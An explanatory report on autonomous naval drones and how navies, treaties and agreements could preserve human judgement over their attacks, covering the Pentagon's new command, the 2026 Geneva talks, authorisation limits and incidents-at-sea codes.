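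The Pentagon is creating an organisation to buy and use drones faster. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, and the team setting it up issued a schedule two months later. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The command's stated mission is to build affordable uncrewed forces quickly and sustain them. The wording Vincent quotes does not mention human judgement, but a one-page memo about deadlines is weak evidence of how the command will treat it.

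The president can create the command under existing law, but its four-star commander would need Senate confirmation, and some of the budget powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a similar command in the Senate committee's bill, with its own authority to test equipment. According to Vincent's account of the memo, the defense secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act. Congress would then lose a chance to attach conditions to the command's powers, such as the committee's rules on supervision.

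### Britain, China and Russia

Britain's policy is close to the American one in practice, though it sounds stricter. A 2022 Ministry of Defence statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". But it accepts that people can control a system by setting its limits beforehand, without supervising it in real time. The policy would probably allow a future armed version of Britain's extra-large UUV to attack with advance authorisation if the limits were tight enough.

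China has supported a ban in principle but defines the weapons narrowly. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, it described unacceptable autonomous weapons as ones that are lethal, have no human control at any stage of the mission, cannot be stopped, strike indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features, hardly any real weapon would qualify. A navy could keep a UUV outside the ban by having it check for a recall order once a day, since it could then be stopped.

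The last column of the table infers what each position would mean for a UUV that hunts warships while out of contact.

| Country | Stated position | Likely result for such a UUV |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Appropriate levels of human judgement | Allowed after review, within limits on time and area |
| Britain | Human involvement that suits the context | Possibly allowed if people set tight limits beforehand |
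| China | Ban on weapons with all five features | Allowed if somebody can recall it at some point |
| Russia | No new binding rules | Existing law of war only |

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties met in Geneva in November 2026 for a review conference. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

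The talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. A group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, Anews reports. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The verb matters because states that agree to negotiate a treaty have accepted a treaty as the goal. Some formal meetings were also cancelled because of Russia's procedural objections.

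The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the result a significant achievement. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said states had missed an opportunity. The ICRC pointed out that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. That figure is larger than the 100 at Geneva partly because more states belong to the UN than to the convention. Voting to negotiate "an instrument" also commits a government to less than supporting binding rules by an early date does.

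#### The case for a treaty

Supporters argue that armed forces are already using these weapons, in wars including those in Ukraine and Sudan, and that the technology will advance faster than the diplomacy. The likely timetable lends this some support. States adopted the protocol on blinding lasers in October 1995, and it took effect in July 1998. If they adopted a protocol on autonomous weapons in November 2028 and it took as long, it would take effect around August 2031, by which time the US Navy plans to have bought at least 16 Orcas.

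Many supporters also object on moral grounds to letting a machine decide to kill. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called such weapons "morally repugnant". This objection does not depend on the error rate, so better sonar would not answer it. It is strongest where a machine picks out individual people and perhaps weaker where a torpedo is aimed at a submarine, although about 50 people may be aboard.

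The ICRC's proposal allows for some of that difference. It would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrict the rest. A UUV that hunts warships would fall mostly under the restrictions, because its target is a vessel. The ICRC's earlier recommendations, from 2021, included limits on targets, duration and area, and a way for people to intervene in time. An armed UUV could meet the first three. It could meet the last only by staying in contact with its operators or by holding fire until it had contacted them, so whether navies could use UUVs this way would depend largely on how that requirement was worded.

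#### The case against a treaty

The opposing states have mainly objected that the law of war already covers every weapon and that a new treaty is unnecessary. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions do apply to armed UUVs. But the one-hour rule does not cover most of them, and lawyers can still dispute whether the definition of a warship allows a UUV to attack at all. Existing law covers what an attack may do more fully than how much control a person must keep.

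Competition is a more serious objection. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that some US defence leaders think the country may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. A navy that kept its human operators could rely on a treaty for protection against a faster rival only if each side could check the other's compliance. An inspector who examined a boat in port could not tell what software it would run at sea. Limits on visible features would be easier to check, but almost any UUV large enough to carry a torpedo could also carry a survey sonar.

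Opponents of a ban also argue that it would block autonomous weapons that could reduce civilian harm by identifying targets more accurately. The public sonar tests do not yet support that claim for ships, although better identification is possible. A treaty could avoid much of the problem by restricting unsupervised attacks while still letting navies use the same software to advise people.

The parties also disagree on how to define autonomous weapons. Under a broad definition, a ban could cover torpedo mines such as CAPTOR and shipboard defences that crews have used for decades, while under one as narrow as China's it would cover almost nothing. Thöni told reporters that the next two years would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate.

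If the experts fail to agree, some observers and former officials want states to consider a process outside the convention, where no single government could block a treaty. States took that route in 1997 to ban anti-personnel land mines. The United States, Russia, China and Israel never joined that treaty, and a similar treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not bind the navies with the most armed drones.

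## Ways to keep time for human judgement

A navy can give its officers more time without waiting for a treaty, by changing what its vehicles carry, what their orders allow and what they do when contact fails. Each change helps with only some losses of time. Early warning, for example, gives a captain longer to judge whether a fast boat is a threat, but it does not let an officer ashore see the ship that a submerged UUV has found.

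| Measure | Loss of time it mainly addresses | Military cost | What an opponent could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors and sentry boats farther out | Fast attackers, many attackers | More vessels to buy and maintain | Positions of surface vessels |
| Harbour booms and nets | Fast attackers, many attackers | Slower movement in and out of port | The barriers, by satellite |
| Limits on area, duration and target type | Lost contact | Missed targets outside the limits | Little, unless the vehicle breaks them |
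| Holding fire when contact is lost | Lost contact | Jamming can stop an attack | Little, without jamming the vehicle |
| Separate approval for each attack | Lost contact | Delay and more transmissions | Almost nothing |
| Taking the first hit | Fast attackers | Loss of some vessels | Conduct in past encounters |

### Earlier detection and barriers

In the earlier calculation, a sentry USV 20 nautical miles out gave a captain 42 minutes to judge a 35-knot boat. With five boats to judge, the captain would still have more than eight minutes for each. But this works only if the attackers pass near the sentry. A circle 20 nautical miles from the ship is about 126 nautical miles around, so a navy would need about 13 sentries to cover it if each could detect small boats at 5 nautical miles.

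A harbour boom costs less and works without identifying anything, but it can't protect a ship at sea, and somebody has to open it whenever a ship leaves. Because it threatens nobody, it gives rivals no reason to speed up their own weapons. Sensors far from home can be more provocative, particularly near a rival's missile submarines.

### Limits on area and target type

Tight limits on what a UUV may attack can prevent some of the worst mistakes, though they don't let a commander see the target. If a UUV may attack only submerged vessels, it should not hit ferries and fishing boats, even if its software is poor at telling them from warships. CAPTOR's torpedo had a limit of this kind. A UUV with this limit could still hit a neutral submarine, and it couldn't attack surface warships.

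Limiting the area can also make alarms more reliable, if a larger share of the vessels there are hostile. A commander can therefore reduce mistakes by keeping an armed UUV away from shipping lanes, although an enemy that learns where the area is can sail round it.

### A ten-day patrol with a 48-hour limit

Suppose a navy sends an armed UUV on a ten-day patrol at 4 knots, with orders to attack enemy landing ships inside a fixed area. Its authorisation to attack expires 48 hours after the last valid message from headquarters. Each new message restarts the 48 hours, but none can extend the authorisation beyond the tenth day. If the 48 hours run out, the software locks the torpedoes and the UUV heads home, still listening for messages.

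Under this rule, the UUV never acts on orders more than two days old, when otherwise they could be ten days old. Headquarters can also disarm the UUV without contacting it, by no longer sending renewals. If two governments agree on a ceasefire that starts in 48 hours, the navy can stop renewing the orders at once and the UUV will be disarmed in time. If the ceasefire starts immediately, the UUV may remain dangerous for up to two days, and its government would have to warn the other side to stay out of the area. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) compares weapons that nobody can recall with the armies at the Battle of New Orleans, which fought after a peace treaty had been signed because the news travelled slowly.

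Regular contact also helps with navigation if the UUV raises an antenna and takes a satellite fix. It travels 192 nautical miles in 48 hours, so an error of 1% of the distance would be about 2 nautical miles. Over ten days without a fix, the error would grow to nearly 10 nautical miles.

However, an enemy may detect the UUV each time it comes up. The table uses two invented figures for each attempt at contact, a 10% chance that it fails and a 2% chance that it reveals the UUV.

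| Attempts at contact | Number during the patrol | Chance that the authorisation expires early | Chance that the enemy detects the UUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 48 hours | 4 | 34% | 8% |
| Every 24 hours | 9 | 7% | 17% |
| Every 12 hours | 19 | About 0.1% | 32% |

Daily attempts look like a reasonable compromise, because a single missed message no longer disarms the UUV. But the calculation treats each failure as independent, and a jammer or a storm could block several messages in a row. If the last message arrived at the end of day two, the authorisation would expire at the end of day four, and the UUV could not attack for the remaining six days. An enemy could therefore disarm it by jamming, without finding it. CSIS calls dependence on a continuous link to an operator a critical weakness of today's drones. A UUV that needs one short message every two days has a much milder form of this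 weakness.

The 48-hour limit deals with outdated orders but, like a recall order, does nothing about mistaken identity.

### Holding fire and asking permission

An armed USV can follow a stricter rule and hold fire as soon as its link fails, but still stay in position. If a USV guarding a ship turned back whenever someone jammed it, it would leave a gap in the screen around the ship. By staying, it could keep watching and report once the link returned.

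A rival could check this rule by jamming the USV in peacetime and watching what it does. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) notes that a rival may provoke an uncrewed vehicle to learn how its owner has programmed it. The rival would also learn from such a test how to stop the USV in wartime, and the USV's owner could load different software the next day.

Of these measures, only separate approval for each attack has a person judge the particular target when the vehicle meets it. It is also safer when there are too many requests to handle in time. If ten USVs request permission within a minute and one officer takes 40 seconds over each request, answering them all takes almost seven minutes. Some targets will escape, but no USV will attack because the officer was busy. With a human on the loop, a USV would attack if the officer was too busy to stop it. The delay is most dangerous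 against a fast opponent, since a boat waiting 30 seconds for approval may be destroyed before the approval arrives.

### Taking the first hit

A navy can accept the risk of holding fire because the boat has no crew. Suppose one in 20 small craft that approach a $40 million USV is an attacker that will sink it unless stopped. Holding fire would cost the navy an average of $2 million per encounter. Firing at every craft would save the USV, but the navy would attack 19 harmless craft for each hostile one.

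CNAS suggested in its 2021 paper that a country could declare a "shoot-second posture", under which its autonomous vehicles fire only if fired upon. If every country did the same, no vehicle would start a fight. Shugart, a retired American submarine officer who also wrote the 2024 CNAS report, adds in *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024) that losing a machine can relieve pressure in a crisis, because leaders can more easily decide not to respond than if a crew had died.

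Firing second is not always safe. In the earlier example of the strait, navy B's USV fired second and still killed four sailors on a ship that had not fired. Firing second also makes little sense for a USV guarding a crewed ship, since the first hit may land on that ship.

Keeping time for human judgement is even harder in wartime. Shugart argues that in the missile age, the first side to attack effectively tends to win. A navy can accept losing one patrol boat because the enemy fired first, but not a vessel that carries a large share of the fleet's missiles.

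### Advance control directives

Somebody has to choose all these rules before the vehicle leaves. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a formal way to do this, called an advance control directive. It is based on the advance care directives in which patients record what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. The military version is meant for swarms, for systems too fast for people to follow, and for systems so slow that nobody can stay attentive.

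The commander would first rehearse the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers, simulation specialists and experienced operators. The simulation would run at a pace people can follow, slowing down a missile defence that takes seconds and speeding up a patrol that takes days. For the ten-day patrol, they could skip the stretches of empty water and spend an afternoon on the moments when the UUV meets another vessel.

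The directive would set out what the vehicle can and can't do, the conditions it may operate in, the missions it may carry out and how much risk the commander accepts. It would also separate the functions the manufacturer answers for from the behaviour the commander authorises. At sea, the software would compare what it detects with the scenarios in the directive, act within its limits and keep a record to hand over when contact resumes.

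Devitt argues that a commander who authorised an attack in advance with only part of the relevant information could not be morally responsible for the result, just as misleading a patient undermines a medical directive. Before the commander signed a list of targets, engineers would therefore have to explain how often the vessel's classifier fails in unfamiliar waters. This would take the commander many hours, and an opponent would probably never see the authorisation.

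The main objection to such directives is that nobody can foresee the circumstances in which they will apply. Devitt concedes that medical directives have often failed for this reason, because a patient's condition changes quickly and real cases rarely match the ones discussed. She replies that machines are easier to limit than people and won't change their minds. But a vehicle that follows its directive will still do the wrong thing if the directive doesn't fit the situation.

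Planners cannot rehearse every scenario. Twenty yes-or-no questions, such as whether the target is moving or another ship is nearby, produce more than a million combinations of answers. Rehearsing one a minute would take about two years without a break. Planners therefore need a default for situations the directive does not cover, and the safest is to hold fire.

The default works only if the software detects that the situation is unfamiliar. A landing ship that has stopped to rescue survivors still looks like a landing ship, so the UUV may wrongly match the situation to one of its scenarios and attack. Devitt acknowledges that it may be extremely hard to build AI that can detect when its judgement is unreliable. Directives are more promising for narrow missions, such as attacking submerged vessels in a closed area, than for hunting ships in a busy strait.

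Planners also have to decide when the vessel should help people. Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel should reveal its position to assist a stranded boat full of civilians. If the directive doesn't mention this, the vessel probably won't help.

### When the controlling ship is lost

A directive should also name who takes over if the ship controlling a group of USVs sinks, a case Shephard raises. At first, the boats can't distinguish a sunken ship from one that has lost its antenna or gone silent to hide. If they switch to a new commander too soon, two ships may send them conflicting orders, but if they wait too long, nobody is in charge of them.

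Suppose a destroyer controls six armed USVs and a frigate is next in line to take control. A missile hits the destroyer at 14:00. The boats hold fire and keep avoiding collisions, and after ten minutes without a signal from the destroyer they accept orders from the frigate. An officer there needs two minutes to understand each boat's situation, so the last boat has an informed commander at 14:22, when the attack on the destroyer may already be over.

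The navy could shorten the delay by sending the frigate a copy of every boat's data from the start, but this would create more radio traffic for an enemy to detect. It could also let the boats fire without a commander, but that would give them the most freedom when the situation was most confused.

A better arrangement is to transfer steering and permission to attack separately. The frigate could take over steering automatically, while permission to attack would lapse until an officer aboard had reviewed the situation and renewed it. Devitt suggests that senior commanders should understand the directive for every autonomous system under them, and the same should apply to a successor. Even so, an enemy that knew about the arrangement would have good reason to attack the controlling ship first.

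### The 1972 agreement and later codes

Navies have also gained time by agreeing on how their ships behave near each other. After a series of dangerous encounters, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. It restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment, set up ways for ships to signal each other, and provided for regular meetings. According to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs negotiated it in two nine-day sessions away from political attention.

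CNAS's 2024 report credits the agreement with reducing the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions, though Soviet warships still deliberately pushed against American ones in the 1980s. A captain who knows what normal behaviour looks like can spend less time working out why another ship is approaching.

Shugart finds that uncrewed warships appear to fall outside the definitions in two later agreements, a 2014 memorandum between the United States and China and the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which several Pacific navies use. Under the memorandum, commanders should not shine lights at another ship's bridge or lasers at its crew. It does not mention blinding a USV's cameras or jamming its control link, although either could remove the human supervisor and trigger whatever rule the boat follows without supervision.

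Shugart offers three ways to close the gap. The United States could declare, alone or with allies, that it will apply the existing rules to uncrewed vessels. It could negotiate small amendments with China. Or the two countries could write a fuller agreement that bans nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed vehicles, sets areas where they would sail unarmed, and creates a signal to show that a vehicle is out of control. A declaration is the quickest option, but China might suspect the motives of a rival that wrote the rules first.

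If A's USV in the strait had signalled that nobody was supervising it, B's officers would have had a reason to keep their survey boat away. But the signal would also encourage B to seize the USV, and a government could send it falsely to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. A submerged UUV would have to reveal its presence to send the signal.

Civilian rules offer limited help. *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human*, from the UN's shipping agency, the IMO, describes the agency's safety code for autonomous ships, which took effect on 1 July 2026. The code is voluntary and covers cargo ships, but naval agreements borrow heavily from civilian ones, so it could give them common terms and procedures.

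A deal between two countries would also leave out many others. *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), counted 60 programmes in 17 countries to develop uncrewed naval vehicles and found that almost half of the vehicles it reviewed could carry weapons.

### Marking, notification and hotlines

In 2021 CNAS proposed an "autonomous incidents agreement" that would include markings, advance notice of deployments and a hotline. Horowitz was still suggesting it in 2026.

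Paint, lights or a radio signal could show how autonomous a vessel is. But a navy can change the software without changing the paint, so a marking is believable only if lying brings no advantage. An observer might also misunderstand the marking, since one boat can use several levels of autonomy on the same patrol. A simpler marking could show that nobody is aboard, but the navy would have to remove it whenever engineers went aboard, and it might encourage an attack.

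Announcing a deployment gives the other side time to brief its captains before they meet the vessels. A navy could say that six USVs will exercise in a certain area next week without revealing how the vessels work. It would rarely do this for a UUV, whose main advantage is that nobody knows where it is.

A hotline is too slow to stop an exchange of fire that lasts a minute, but it can help in the hours that follow. In the strait, officers from the two navies could have spoken at 02:10 and agreed to pull their vessels back, an hour before A's head of government heard of the deaths. The call could have given both sides more time even if it didn't settle who fired first. Both sides also have to be willing to use the line in a crisis. Shugart wrote in 2024 that China seemed to treat military contacts as a reward for good American behaviour, and so was least willing to use them when relations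 were worst.

### Why software limits are hard to inspect

Inspectors have checked compliance with some arms agreements by taking physical measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, although a treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable instrument can show whether an uncrewed surface vessel will wait for approval before it fires.

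Reading the code would not settle the matter either. There is no agreed way to predict a neural network's behaviour from its settings, and the navy could replace the software after the inspectors left. The navy would also be reluctant to show the code, because a rival could use it to design better decoys.

Outward behaviour is easier to check. The table draws on the lists in CNAS's 2024 report.

| An opponent could often check | An opponent probably could not check |
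|---|---|
| Where a surface vessel is and how fast it moves | Whether software or an operator is steering |
| Whether it follows the rules for avoiding collisions | What it will do if someone attacks or comes too close |
| Its lights, markings and broadcasts | Who owns or controls it |
| Whether some types carry visible weapons | How many vehicles are in an area |

An opponent can't always tell how a naval drone is armed by looking at it. The US Navy's new medium unmanned surface vessels (USVs) carry their payloads in shipping containers, which could hold either missiles or sonar equipment. Unmanned underwater vehicles (UUVs) are even harder to assess, since an opponent may not know they are there.

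Agreements are more likely to work if they limit the visible behaviour of surface vessels. For example, two navies could agree that their uncrewed boats will stay at least 2 nautical miles from each other's warships in peacetime. A boat that crossed that line at 35 knots would take 206 seconds to reach the warship. If confirming the track and acting took a minute, the captain would have 146 seconds to decide. Radar can show whether a boat keeps its distance, and crossing the line would itself be a warning. The rule would not bind fishing boats, so it would help less in crowded water.

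Each side would also have some reason to obey, because a boat that came too close would risk being sunk. According to CNAS's 2021 paper, rules of this kind are ideal because they require the least trust.

No such rule will stop a government that wants a confrontation. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and then collided with it. Shugart writes in his CNAS report that this would have broken the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew, but he doubts that a rule covering drones would have prevented it. Agreements can still limit the harm when fighting breaks out. When Indian and Chinese troops fought on their disputed border in 2020, they used fists and clubs, partly because earlier agreements had restricted firearms there.

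Shugart would let either side suspend most of the measures at any time, and he expects them to matter less in a full crisis. Navies may not accept them otherwise. Even then, he wrote in a report covered by Breaking Defense, negotiation would be "a tough slog". Negotiators would also have little earlier work to build on. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a workshop that the charity helped fund with a $100,000 grant. One participant thought people had spent more hours on such measures that day than in all the years before.
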